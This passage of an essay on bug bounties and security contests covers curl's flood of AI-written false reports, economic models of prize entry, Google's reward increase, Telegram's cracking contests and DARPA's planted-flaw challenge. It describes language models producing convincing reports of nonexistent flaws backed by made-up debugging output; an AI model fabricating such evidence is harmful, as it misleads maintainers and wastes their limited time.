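By early 2019 HackerOne claimed more than 200,000 registered hackers. The 100 with the highest reputation, a score that rewards valid reports, had submitted 40,690 of the platform's almost 72,000 reports, or about 57%, according to Walshe and Simpson. The top five accounted for almost 10%. An earlier study they cite found that more than half of all hackers had submitted only one report.

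Sridhar and Ng quote a less extreme figure, that the top 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid submissions. The two sets of numbers must cover different groups or periods, since 100 people are only 0.05% of 200,000, but in both a small minority does a very large part of the work.

The number of people who sign up is a poor measure of effort, as it was in the Swiss intrusion test. A programme's organisers may well learn more from two of the best testers than from a thousand beginners. The best testers also spread their work across many programmes. The top ten on Bugcrowd had contributed to an average of 118 each.

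### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer may need hours to confirm that the flaw isn't real. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one such report, which named a function that curl doesn't have and offered made-up debugging output as evidence of a crash that never happened.

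In 2025 curl received a report about every 50 hours, more than twice the rate of earlier years, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. The Linux news site LWN has described several defences that Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough.

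In January 2026 the project received seven reports in sixteen hours, none of them a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of that month to remove the incentive to submit such reports. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, so it had worked well for most of the time it ran. Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

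Stenberg (2026) confirms in *ignore the slop* that the false reports had practically disappeared by spring. Closing the bounty may have helped, but he mainly credits better AI tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says countless other projects had seen the same change, many of them not on HackerOne. By April, the maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had told him of the same trend.

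Reports also kept coming when curl offered no reward. In April it was getting about one a day, twice the rate of 2025. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in the bounty's earlier years. Another 30% described ordinary bugs.

### Real flaws in bulk

By May 2026, halfway through one release cycle, people using AI tools had found eleven confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. That matched the record for a full release, set after a professional audit in 2016, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*. A separate scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code with Anthropic's Mythos model found one low-severity flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos found bigger or more advanced problems than earlier models.

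Many people now run the same tools on the same code, so they find the same flaws. Maintainers can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing software HAProxy, argues that keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready is pointless, because someone else can publish them the next day.

Atefi and colleagues' data on rediscovery end in 2022, before this change, and may well understate today's rates. Attackers can run these tools too, so a flaw that a widely available tool can find deserves a quick repair, even if human testers have missed it for twenty years.

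Maintainers don't have enough time to check the reports, and checking was also the bottleneck with Anthropic's attack on AES. The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support, so that its maintainers could rest (OpenNET, *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*). In October it received about ten reports a day for a week or so (Stenberg 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). Thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication at the time.

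Since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anybody can help to assess and repair them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. He accepts the risk because serious flaws stay private and more than 90% of submissions over the last few years were rated below high severity. The project has not brought back its bounty. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it never pays for reports and asks people to write them briefly and in their own voice.

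| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier years of the bounty | About 6 a month | 15% | Not stated |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% | 30% |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

The last row comes from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for flaws. curl's maintainers had asked to join, and on 5 November they received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and the rest low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong, because the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described.

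The scan identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged the findings themselves, so the score isn't skewed by a seller choosing which results to publish. But they had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, partly to cope with the flood of reports, so some of the other 36 problems might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The 11% is therefore not strictly comparable with the 15% from the bounty years.

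Stenberg adds that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into. Many depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to choose. The team still had to read every long report and usually write the fix itself. Eleven of the bugs from the scan were still open on 18 November, and Stenberg was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

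## How do rewards decide who searches and what they report?

People kept sending reports to curl after Stenberg stopped paying for them, so money can't be the only reason people search. But rewards still matter a good deal, because they affect whether people start looking, which flaws they look for and what they do with the flaws they find.

### A simple model of entry

Suppose an organiser offers a prize V for a flaw that exists with probability q. Each searcher spends c in time and equipment and, if the flaw exists, finds it with probability p, independently of everyone else. If several people find it, one of them gets the whole prize. With n searchers, the chance that at least one finds an existing flaw is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They all have an equal chance of the prize, so each can expect to gain

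qV[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/n − c

People keep joining until one more searcher would expect to lose money.

Let p be 5% and c be $4,000, which pays for 32 hours at $125 an hour. Cordian's *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) quotes a passage in which Bruce Schneier assumed that rate for a competent cryptanalyst.

| Prize | Chance that a flaw exists | People who search | Chance that they find the flaw, if it exists |
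| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $75,000 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| $100,000 | 100% | 10 | 40% |
| $200,000 | 100% | 45 | 90% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 10 | 40% |

Nobody searches for a prize below c/(pq), because even a lone searcher would expect to lose money. That threshold is $80,000 if the flaw certainly exists and $160,000 if there is a 50% chance that it does. Just above the threshold, a bigger prize attracts many more searchers. If the flaw certainly exists, doubling the prize from $100,000 to $200,000 brings in more than four times as many people. Schneier made the same point with rougher sums. A $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, which he thought was too little even to dig through the code. He thought a prize only "starts to become interesting" at $1 million.

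The effect of q means that the same prize attracts fewer people as engineers remove flaws from a system, because outsiders have less reason to expect another one. An organiser who wants the same amount of searching after a round of repairs has to offer a larger prize.

The model crudely assumes that everyone has the same costs and skills and knows the odds. In reality, nobody knows the odds, and people's costs and skills differ, so participation would rise more smoothly with the prize than it does in the table.

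### Searchers who think alike

The 90% in the table also depends on the 45 searches being independent. If all 45 people run the same program, which has a 5% chance of detecting the flaw, the crowd's chance is also 5%. If they split into five groups, each with its own method, the crowd's chance is about 23%.

Most people would not enter if they knew that they all shared one method. Together they would have a single 5% chance at $200,000, which is worth $10,000 and covers the costs of two searchers. The other 43 would enter only if they wrongly believed that their methods were different.

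For example, curl gets repeat reports from people using the same AI tools. Organisers can respond by paying for variety, as the drone-testing competition does.

### How large should the crowd be?

Many organisers let anyone enter their contests, although economists used to advise keeping them small. Each extra rival reduces everyone else's chance of winning, and so their reason to work hard. In some models, the ideal number of competitors is two.

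Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the advice on 9,661 contests from TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The contests covered only 645 problems, so the researchers could compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. With more rivals, scores fell across the whole range, most of all among the better performers. But the best score in each group held up better than the rest, because each extra competitor added another chance of an exceptional answer.

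The net effect of adding competitors depended on how uncertain the problem was, which Boudreau and his colleagues measured by how many fields of knowledge its solution drew on. More competitors improved the best result on uncertain problems, but on routine ones the loss of effort outweighed the gain. Searching for a serious flaw resembles the uncertain case, because the organiser usually needs only one person to succeed and can't say in advance which approach will work. The comparison is loose, since TopCoder's entrants knew that every problem had a solution.

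Theory has also become more favorable to open entry. Korpeoglu (2015) points out that having more contestants raises the expected quality of the runner-up's entry, so anyone who wants to win has to work harder.

Size has limits, though. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, analyse a version of the entry model in which people have different costs and each knows only their own. Anyone whose cost is below a certain threshold searches, and the threshold falls as the organiser invites more people. In one of their examples, each searcher has a 50% chance of success, and costs are spread evenly between a quarter of the prize and one and a quarter times the prize:

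| People invited | Chance of success | Chance of success if the lowest cost is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 48% | 78% |
| 100 | 74% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 79% | Over 99% |

In the middle column, the chance never rises above about 80%, even with an unlimited crowd, because only about three people think it worth searching. In the last column, costs range from zero to the full prize, so a large enough crowd includes many people who will search for a very small reward.

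Inviting more people can even reduce the chance of success. In another example, the chance falls from 31% with two people to 29% with four before recovering. The drop is small and happens when the flaw is easy to find. In the model, inviting more people does not reduce the chance of success if the flaw is difficult enough.

### What happened when Google raised its prices

The best evidence on pay comes from Google. Rewards in its main bounty programme had barely changed since 2013 when the company raised them sharply in July 2024. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same.

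Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the six months after the change with the eighteen months before it. They removed duplicates and counted only flaws that Google's reviewers classified as vulnerabilities. The reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit".

| | Flaws a month, before | Flaws a month, after | Change in number | Change in average payment |
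| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% |

The total number of reports rose only about 0.2% for each 1% rise in pay, at the upper end of the range Sridhar and Ng had estimated for HackerOne. The number of high-merit reports rose faster than the pay for them. Reports of Tier 0 flaws also increased, by three a month from a very low base.

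The evidence that the higher rewards increased the total is poor. Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024 on top of any existing trend, and the jump they found could easily have been chance. The increase in the total also disappears if one leaves out flaws in Google's cloud products, for which Google launched a separate programme that October. The evidence is stronger for Tier 0. The jump there is unlikely to be chance, and two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same had no comparable increase.

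The numbers are small, however. Google received about 27 high-merit reports in the eighteen months before the change and about 28 in the six months after. Google's own reviewers decide which reports are high-merit, so a change in their habits could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues were all affiliated with Google, although that gave them data outsiders could not have obtained.

After the rewards rose, about as many people sent their first report each month as before, but more of them went on to find many flaws. People already in the programme also found a larger share of the high-merit and Tier 0 flaws than before. The higher rewards seem to have redirected skilled people and attracted a few more, which is probably what an organiser with too many poor reports would want.

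### Rules for dividing the money

The size of the reward is only part of the design, since the rule for dividing it also influences behaviour.

| Rule | What it encourages | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first finder takes everything | Speed, and secrecy between searchers | People who expect to come second stay away |
| The price depends on severity | Work on serious flaws | Disputes over grades; neglect of whatever pays least |
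| Finders share a pool | Entry by people who dislike risk | A finder can bring in friends to claim extra shares |
| A leaderboard ranks the searchers | Steady work by people near the top | A flood of easy reports, if the score counts volume |
| The price rises until somebody claims it | A search as soon as the price covers its cost | Finders wait for a higher price |

If finders share the prize equally, a searcher's average gain in the entry model stays the same, because each searcher has a larger chance of winning part of the prize instead of a smaller chance of winning all of it. Prizes fixed by rank differ because the organiser keeps the second prize if only one person finds the flaw. In *Crowdsearch*, a single prize gives the highest chance of success for a given budget, and equal prizes for every rank give the lowest.

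Splitting a prize budget can be better value than offering a single prize. In one example, there are two potential searchers and the organiser values finding the flaw at twice the prize budget. Splitting the budget 75 to 25 lowers the chance of success from 89% to 84%, but saves enough in payouts to leave the organiser slightly better off. When a missed flaw could kill somebody, the single prize's extra five percentage points are presumably worth more than the saving.

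Google's experience supports the idea that a price list steers people. After the change, the share of flaws in Tier 2, the second-lowest tier, fell by about half, while the shares of the top two tiers rose. This steering is useful if the organiser has ranked its products correctly, but it draws people away from any dangerous component placed in a low tier.

Evidence on leaderboards is thinner. The people at the top of HackerOne's reputation ranking might have submitted as many reports without the ranking. Boudreau and colleagues mention a conjecture from sociology that status, like money, motivates people less when competition is intense.

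The rising price is also a way to measure security. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by its cost to break, the lowest price at which somebody will supply a new flaw in it. The organiser starts with a low offer and raises it until someone claims it. Buyers can compare this price across products much more easily than a count of flaws.

In the entry model, such a price reflects people's doubts about whether a flaw exists as well as the strength of the system. With the figures used above, searching begins at $80,000 if people are sure a flaw exists and at $160,000 if they think the chance is even, although the flaw is equally hard to find in both cases. Someone who has already found a flaw may also hold out for more. Only the fear that someone else will claim first makes them hurry, and that fear is weakest for the most obscure flaws.

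### Paying people to find a planted flaw

If searchers stay away because they doubt there is anything to find, an organiser can plant a flaw and offer a separate prize for finding it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose this in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*. They show that one planted flaw is enough, and that it helps most when the organiser has a small budget or puts a high value on finding real flaws.

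The effect can be large in the simple entry model. When there was a 50% chance that a real flaw existed, a $100,000 prize attracted nobody. If the organiser instead offers $40,000 for a real flaw and $60,000 for a planted one that every searcher will find, with the winner of the $60,000 drawn at random from them, 18 people enter. They have a 60% chance of finding a real flaw if there is one.

This assumes that $4,000 of work covers both searches. But a person who found the planted flaw within an hour might submit it and stop searching. The organiser could hide it better, but a flaw that is harder to find attracts fewer people. Gersbach and colleagues support the idea with a model and numerical examples, not a trial with real searchers.

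People also need to trust that the planted flaw exists. The organiser can publish a cryptographic commitment to it before the search begins and open the commitment afterwards, using the same sealed-envelope technique as the Swiss voting system. The number of people who report the planted flaw roughly indicates how many are looking and how far they have got. Staff short of time can start with reports from those people, who have at least shown that they can find something.

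### Motives other than money

Walshe and Simpson (2022), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, list rewards including cash, company T-shirts, public recognition and jobs. In the research they review, two interview studies found groups of people who look for flaws as a hobby, and a 2019 HackerOne report named learning as one of the main motives besides money. Two other researchers, however, treated money as the only motive.

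Google's results suggest that each view is right about a different group of people. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who earn much of their income from finding flaws, from incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product. Incidental researchers are the larger group, and once the payment makes writing a report worthwhile, a higher one makes little difference to them. That would explain why the number of newcomers hardly changed. This is an interpretation, because the data don't show why anyone took part.

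Enjoyment and practice attract searchers just as a lower cost would. If each searcher in the entry model gets $1,000 worth of fun or practice from the work, the $100,000 prize attracts 23 people instead of 10, and the chance of finding the flaw rises from 40% to 69%. Reputation can have the same effect, as it probably did for the cryptographers who broke SIKE.

Volunteers choose what interests them. Schneier complained that reverse-engineering a product, or working out how it functions from the finished article, is boring. An organiser who relies on enthusiasm may get a thorough test of the clever parts of a system and no test of the dull ones. Dull parts can fail too, so organisers may need to pay the most for tedious work.

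### Legal risk and secrecy

The risk of a lawsuit makes searching more expensive. In the entry model, a 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill adds $1,000 to each searcher's expected cost. With the prize still at $100,000, the number of people who search falls from ten to one, and the organiser has a 5% chance of learning about the flaw.

A safe harbour reduces this risk. Walshe and Simpson note that a programme may be ethically questionable if it invites people to test its systems without properly authorising them.

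In 2015, 94% of the 2,000 large companies on a Forbes list had no formal way for a researcher to report a flaw, according to Frei and Rochford's *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021). That figure is old, and bounties have spread since. Frei and Rochford add that even where a reporting policy exists, threatening legal language, non-disclosure agreements and a refusal to credit the finder can put people off.

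An academic gives up more than a professional bounty hunter by signing a secrecy agreement. Academics work largely for publications, so an agreement that delays or forbids publication takes away most of their reward. Lewis, Pereira and Teague worked outside the Swiss agreement, but a stricter organiser might have deterred them. Some secrecy is reasonable when repairs take a long time, as they do in aviation, but an organiser can reduce the loss to academics by promising a date after which the finder may publish.

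### Keeping a flaw back or selling it elsewhere

Someone who finds a flaw can delay reporting it or never report it. Another reply to Schneier's essay, under the same title as Cordian's, argues that some successful contestants will keep quiet until the product is on sale, then exploit the flaw for a far greater reward. This was one person's opinion on a mailing list, and contestants who successfully kept quiet would leave no record to confirm it. But the reply identifies a danger of testing a product before its release, when a flaw may be worth less to a criminal than it will be later.

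Delaying a report can also be legal. Someone who finds a flaw in a car charger in March may wait to report it until Pwn2Own Automotive the following January. Users stay exposed in the meantime, and the finder risks losing the prize if somebody else reports the flaw first. The cluster of flaws reported at such an event therefore partly reflects the contest date and cannot be used to measure how quickly people find flaws.

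Special events can also pull people away from routine testing. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a small group of its best researchers. Wang and colleagues say this drew the researchers away from the regular programme. Their figures exclude flaws from grants and events, so they may understate the effect of the price rise.

Other buyers compete for the same flaws. Frei and Rochford report that some previously unknown flaws in widely used software sell for more than $1 million, often to brokers and state agencies that want to use them. These buyers keep their purchases secret, so the flaws stay unfixed until somebody else finds them or an attack exposes them. Some large companies have raised their offers to compete, and Walshe and Simpson mention bounties of $1 million from Apple.

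For most flaws, though, the bounty is probably the only serious offer. Wang and colleagues say that brokers often pay orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes but want a much narrower selection of flaws. Many finders would refuse to sell to brokers at any price. The competition matters most for the few flaws that would do the most harm, which are the ones an organiser most needs to hear about.

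Frei and Rochford propose a public or industry-wide bounty programme of last resort to buy flaws in software whose makers can't afford their own. They estimate that buying 81% of the medium-to-critical flaws in 2020, at $50,000 to $250,000 each depending on severity, would have cost about $1.7 billion. They compare this with global cybercrime losses, which they put at roughly $1 trillion a year.

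The comparison assumes a fixed number of flaws. Prices that high would surely bring in more reports, but Frei and Rochford themselves list, among the ways people cheat bounties, developers writing flaws so that they can be reported later. A price of $250,000 per flaw would give developers a considerable incentive to do this.

### The organiser as judge

The organiser has a conflict of interest in deciding how much each report earns, as well as which reports are valid. Google publishes maximum rewards, but its own reviewers set the final amount and make deductions for problems such as a poor report or an attack that works only in limited conditions. After the increase, when the maximum was $101,010, the average payment was $4,175. The gap shows how much of the reward depends on the reviewers' judgement, but it isn't evidence of unfairness, since most flaws are far less serious than the worst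 kind.

Searchers who expect unfair treatment value the prize less. In the entry model, a 20% chance that the organiser will wrongly refuse to pay cuts the expected value of a $100,000 prize to $80,000 and the number of searchers from ten to one. A large programme that needs the same skilled people every year therefore has much more to lose by treating them unfairly than the organiser of a single contest does.

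Organisers also choose how ambitious a test to pay for. Cordian argues that a company wants to know what existing methods can do to its product but has almost no interest in funding research that could destroy the product, so it keeps the prize modest. The RSA puzzles fit this description well. Microsoft's SIKE prize was also modest, but it went to an attack that broke the whole scheme.

An outside judge, like the one in the Swiss intrusion test of 2019, reduces the organiser's conflict of interest, and so does an outside fund, like the one that paid curl's rewards. But the organiser still decides what is in scope, which is why the shuffle flaw fell outside the Swiss test.

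## What does it show when nobody claims the prize?

Organisers often present an unclaimed prize as evidence that a system is secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the contest was to expose a flaw if one existed, which organisers seldom measure. Engineers can estimate this likelihood by planting flaws and counting how many the testers find, or by checking how often different testers find the same flaws. Both estimates apply only to attackers who search in much the same way as the testers.

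### Schneier's objections

Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, argues that a product that survives a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never faced one. His reasons are that the rules are generally unfair, nobody controls the analysis, and prizes are poor incentives.

Cryptanalysts normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, and they value partial results. Contest organisers often gave contestants much less information. Jaws Technologies published an encrypted file, kept the encryption method secret and offered a prize for the original text. In the mid-1980s the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize for decrypting a file. Nobody won it, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using differential and linear cryptanalysis among other methods.

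The effort that goes into a contest is also hard to measure. Schneier asks whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on an attack have done 1,000 hours of analysis or have all tried the same things. They may not even be competent. He also thinks the size of the prize is not the only thing that matters to skilled people, who don't trust unfamiliar companies to judge the results fairly and would rather do paid work or analyse something they can publish a paper about.

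Schneier allows a few exceptions, including the RSA puzzles, the AES competition and his own Twofish prize. In those cases the designs were public and researchers already wanted to study them. Cordian agreed and added that contests only draw attention to research that already exists.

The debate was then about two years old. In 1996 Gene Spafford of Purdue University had called hacker challenges harmful, partly because they encourage companies to ship a product, wait for somebody to break it and then patch it. Three sponsors replied, including one that had offered $10,000 to anyone who broke into its Macintosh server. It conceded that a contest is a poor test, but said it had wanted to make people aware of security products for such servers. It also pointed out that engineers test cars by crashing them. That comparison is weak, because engineers design crash tests to resemble real accidents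 and then measure the damage.

Netscape said its bug bounty supplemented its own testing, and that it did not treat an unclaimed reward as proof of security. The third sponsor, Community ConneXion, ran its challenges to show that other companies' products were insecure. One successful attack is enough to show that, but a product may still be insecure after any number of failed attacks.

### The prizes for breaking Telegram

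Telegram, a messaging app, encrypts messages with its own protocol, MTProto. In the winter of 2013–14 it offered $200,000 to anyone who could decrypt a user's traffic. According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, the company would either find a vulnerability and fix it or get "indirect evidence that decrypting our traffic is no easy task". Entrants received the app's source code, a description of the encryption and a live log of all traffic between the server and a user named Paul. Every day Paul sent a secret email address to his friend Nick, and entrants had to discover it to win. They could send altered data to the server but could not control the server itself.

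Within days, someone with the username x7mz reported a serious flaw that no entrant could have used. It affected Secret Chats, an optional mode in which not even Telegram's server should be able to read the messages. Valsorda's *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I’ve Ever Seen* explains how it worked.

Two phones set up a Secret Chat by exchanging numbers through the server. Alice's phone picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, and Bob's phone picks *b* and sends gᵇ, where g is public and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each phone raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret, so both arrive at the same key. A dishonest server can send both phones gᵗ instead, where *t* is a number it chose. It then shares one key with Alice, K₁ = gᵃᵗ, and another with Bob, K₂ = gᵇᵗ. The users could normally notice this because each app displays a picture derived from its key, and the two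 pictures would differ.

Telegram had added a further step. Each phone combined its key with a number supplied by the server, called a nonce, using XOR (⊕), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The server could send Bob any nonce N₂ and send Alice

N₁ = K₁ ⊕ K₂ ⊕ N₂

Alice's final key, K₁ ⊕ N₁, then equals Bob's, K₂ ⊕ N₂. For example, if K₁ is 110, K₂ is 011 and Bob's nonce is 000, the server sends Alice 101 and both phones end up with 011. The pictures match, and the server can read the whole conversation.

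Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) announced a $100,000 reward for x7mz but said the flaw he found would not have helped him win the contest. Telegram said the nonces protected phones that were bad at generating random numbers. Valsorda rejects this explanation because the server, which supplied the nonces, is the attacker that Secret Chats are meant to keep out. If Telegram had paid only for results that met the contest's success test, x7mz would have received nothing for the most important flaw anyone found that winter.

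eTeknix's *Earn $300,000 for Cracking Telegram Messenger* reports that the first contest produced no winner. Telegram announced another later in 2014. This time entrants could act as the server and alter anything that passed between Paul and Nick. Telegram offered $300,000 for the secret address and $100,000 for getting a forged message accepted. But the rules assumed that both users' apps made every security check Telegram recommends, and that the users always compared their key pictures through a separate channel. The contest also left out the ordinary encryption layer between the apps and the server.

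Nobody won that contest either, according to Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015). The company then released the keys so anyone could check that the messages could be decrypted. It also cited its contests as an incentive for outside experts to scrutinise Secret Chats.

Researchers soon found weaknesses outside the contest. Jakobsen and Orlandi audited the app's code in spring 2015 and reported in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* that its encryption failed a standard definition of security. An attacker could add a random block to the end of an encrypted message, and the recipient's phone would still decrypt it to the same text. They stress that this weakness is theoretical and that they saw no way to use it to read messages. It probably would not have won the $100,000, since the recipient still gets the same text. A prize for the best analysis, like the one for Twofish, could have rewarded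 their finding.

*Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues, 2022) studied the layer of encryption that the second contest had left out. Two of the attacks targeted the protocol, and one of those was practical. A third exploited small differences in how long three official apps took to process data, and the fourth let an attacker get between a user and the server while they agreed on a key. Telegram fixed all four flaws, according to MyBroadband. The app had moved to a newer version of MTProto since the contests, so some of these flaws may not have existed when the contests ran.

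Later work has also challenged the Telegram contest's assumption that apps make every check. Von Arx and Paterson (2022) found that attackers could replay old messages to three unofficial pieces of Telegram software, and that many others failed to implement the protocol securely. Telegram says its standing bounty, which offers $100,000 or more for the worst protocol flaws, also generally excludes mistakes by outside developers.

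The contests also tested only whether somebody could read or forge a message. Symbolic Software's *On Our Telegram MTProto Review* (2026) describes how an observer could track a device without decrypting anything. Each encrypted message carries a 64-bit identifier that anyone watching the network can recover, and in Symbolic Software's tests the identifier stayed the same when a device changed networks or used a virtual private network. Telegram has said that the identifier changes regularly and reveals no user information. A firm that provides infrastructure for Telegram commissioned the review, but Symbolic Software says the review's main technical conclusions went against that firm's preferences.

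None of this later work shows how to read the Secret Chats of two careful users, which was the challenge in the second contest. Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues (2025) also proved, under stated assumptions, that the key exchange between Telegram's apps and its servers is secure. The second null result was therefore probably right about the narrow question the contest tested, but a user would have been wrong to conclude from it that Telegram was secure in general.

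### How far a null result should change a belief

Schneier goes too far when he says an unwon contest of the Jaws kind "means nothing". Any test with some chance of exposing a flaw provides some evidence when it fails to find one, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let q be the probability, before the test, that a system has a flaw of a certain kind. Let d be the probability that the test would expose the flaw if it existed. After a null result, the probability that the system has the flaw is

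q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + 1 − q]

Suppose 500 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, and prize contests expose 40% of those flaws. The contests catch 200 of the flawed systems. The prize goes unclaimed for the other 300 and for the 500 sound systems, so 300 of the 800 systems with unclaimed prizes, or 37.5%, still have a flaw.

| Chance that the contest would expose a flaw (d) | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
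| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 40% | 6% | 37.5% | 84% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

In the entry model, when people put the chance of a flaw at 50%, a $200,000 prize gave a 40% chance of detection. A $100,000 prize attracted no entrants, so if it goes unclaimed, the estimate should stay at 50%. The organiser could advertise either prize going unclaimed in the same words.

Schneier's objections are all reasons to think d is low. To win, someone has to look for the flaw, find it, be able to use it within the rules and report it. Suppose searchers would find 90% of the flaws the rules allow, but the rules exclude half of the likely flaws and a fifth of the finders would keep quiet. Then d is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, and a null result lowers a 50% belief that a flaw exists only to 39%.

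Repeating the contest helps only if the new searchers do something different. If nobody claims the prize in two independent contests, each with a 40% chance of detecting a flaw that exists, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to about 26%. If the second crowd repeats what the first one did, the probability stays at 37.5%, where it was after the first contest.

Even for the HACMS red team, which had far better access than most contestants get, nobody put a number on d.

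### Planting flaws to measure detection

An organiser can measure d by hiding known flaws in a system and counting how many the testers find. DARPA did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition between automated systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers built the final, held in August 2025. They planted 63 flaws in versions of real programs, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most by hand, taking ideas from old flaws, so that a language model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer. A few were real flaws that had come up during preparation. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

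The table combines semifinal figures from DARPA (2024) with figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Counts are totals across all teams.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | Not stated | 11 |

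The number of planted flaws was less certain than it should have been. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70, which would mean 77% were found, but DARPA later reviewed the total and reduced it to 63. Chance adds some uncertainty too, because if the 63 were a random sample of flaws of their kind, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 92%.

With d at 86%, a null result from all seven systems would lower the estimated chance that a flaw exists from one in two to one in eight. That is strong evidence, but only about flaws like the planted ones. Every scored challenge came with harnesses, short programs that feed inputs into part of the software, and a flaw counted only if an input could reach it through a harness. The organisers did not score five projects that had no harnesses. A real attacker could also attack the parts that no harness reaches.

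The same data give a rough estimate, almost certainly too low, of how many real flaws the systems missed. If the systems found real flaws at the same 86% rate as planted ones, the 18 they found would imply a total of about 21, with only three missed. But developers had already removed many of the easier flaws, so the real ones left were probably harder to find than the planted ones. Also, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, teams could not score for flaws in older code when the task was to check a recent change, so they had little reason to look there.

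DARPA's detection rate is also more than a year old. The AI tools that now find so many bugs in curl may well do better, and so may attackers' tools. A detection rate applies only to the testers and tools it was measured with, so organisers need to measure it again when either changes.

Telegram could easily have planted a flaw in its second contest by putting the 2013 nonce flaw back into some of the conversations and checking whether anybody exploited it. If nobody had, the company would have learned that its null result was very weak evidence of security.

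### Estimating the total from overlap

If there are no planted flaws, two teams working separately can provide an estimate. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws there are, its 20 findings are a third of 60. The general formula is

total ≈ (first team's findings × second team's findings) / shared findings

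The two teams have found 40 different flaws between them, so about 20 are left to find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that nobody adds or repairs flaws in the meantime. The teams must also agree on when two reports describe the same flaw.

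Flaws are rarely equally easy to find, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 10 easy flaws that both teams are certain to find, and 200 hard ones. The first team also finds 20 of the hard flaws, and the second finds 10. They would expect about 11 findings in common, so the formula gives a total of about 55, when the real total is 210.

Similar methods cause the same problem. If two teams run the same AI tool on curl and get the same 30 findings, the formula estimates a total of 30, which implies that none are left to find. Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If one team tests only the server and the other only the app, they share no findings and the formula gives no finite answer.

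An attacker who uses a new method is the worst case. Comparing the results of two teams that used the older methods could not have shown how weak SIKE was. The comparison also provides no estimate when neither team has found anything.
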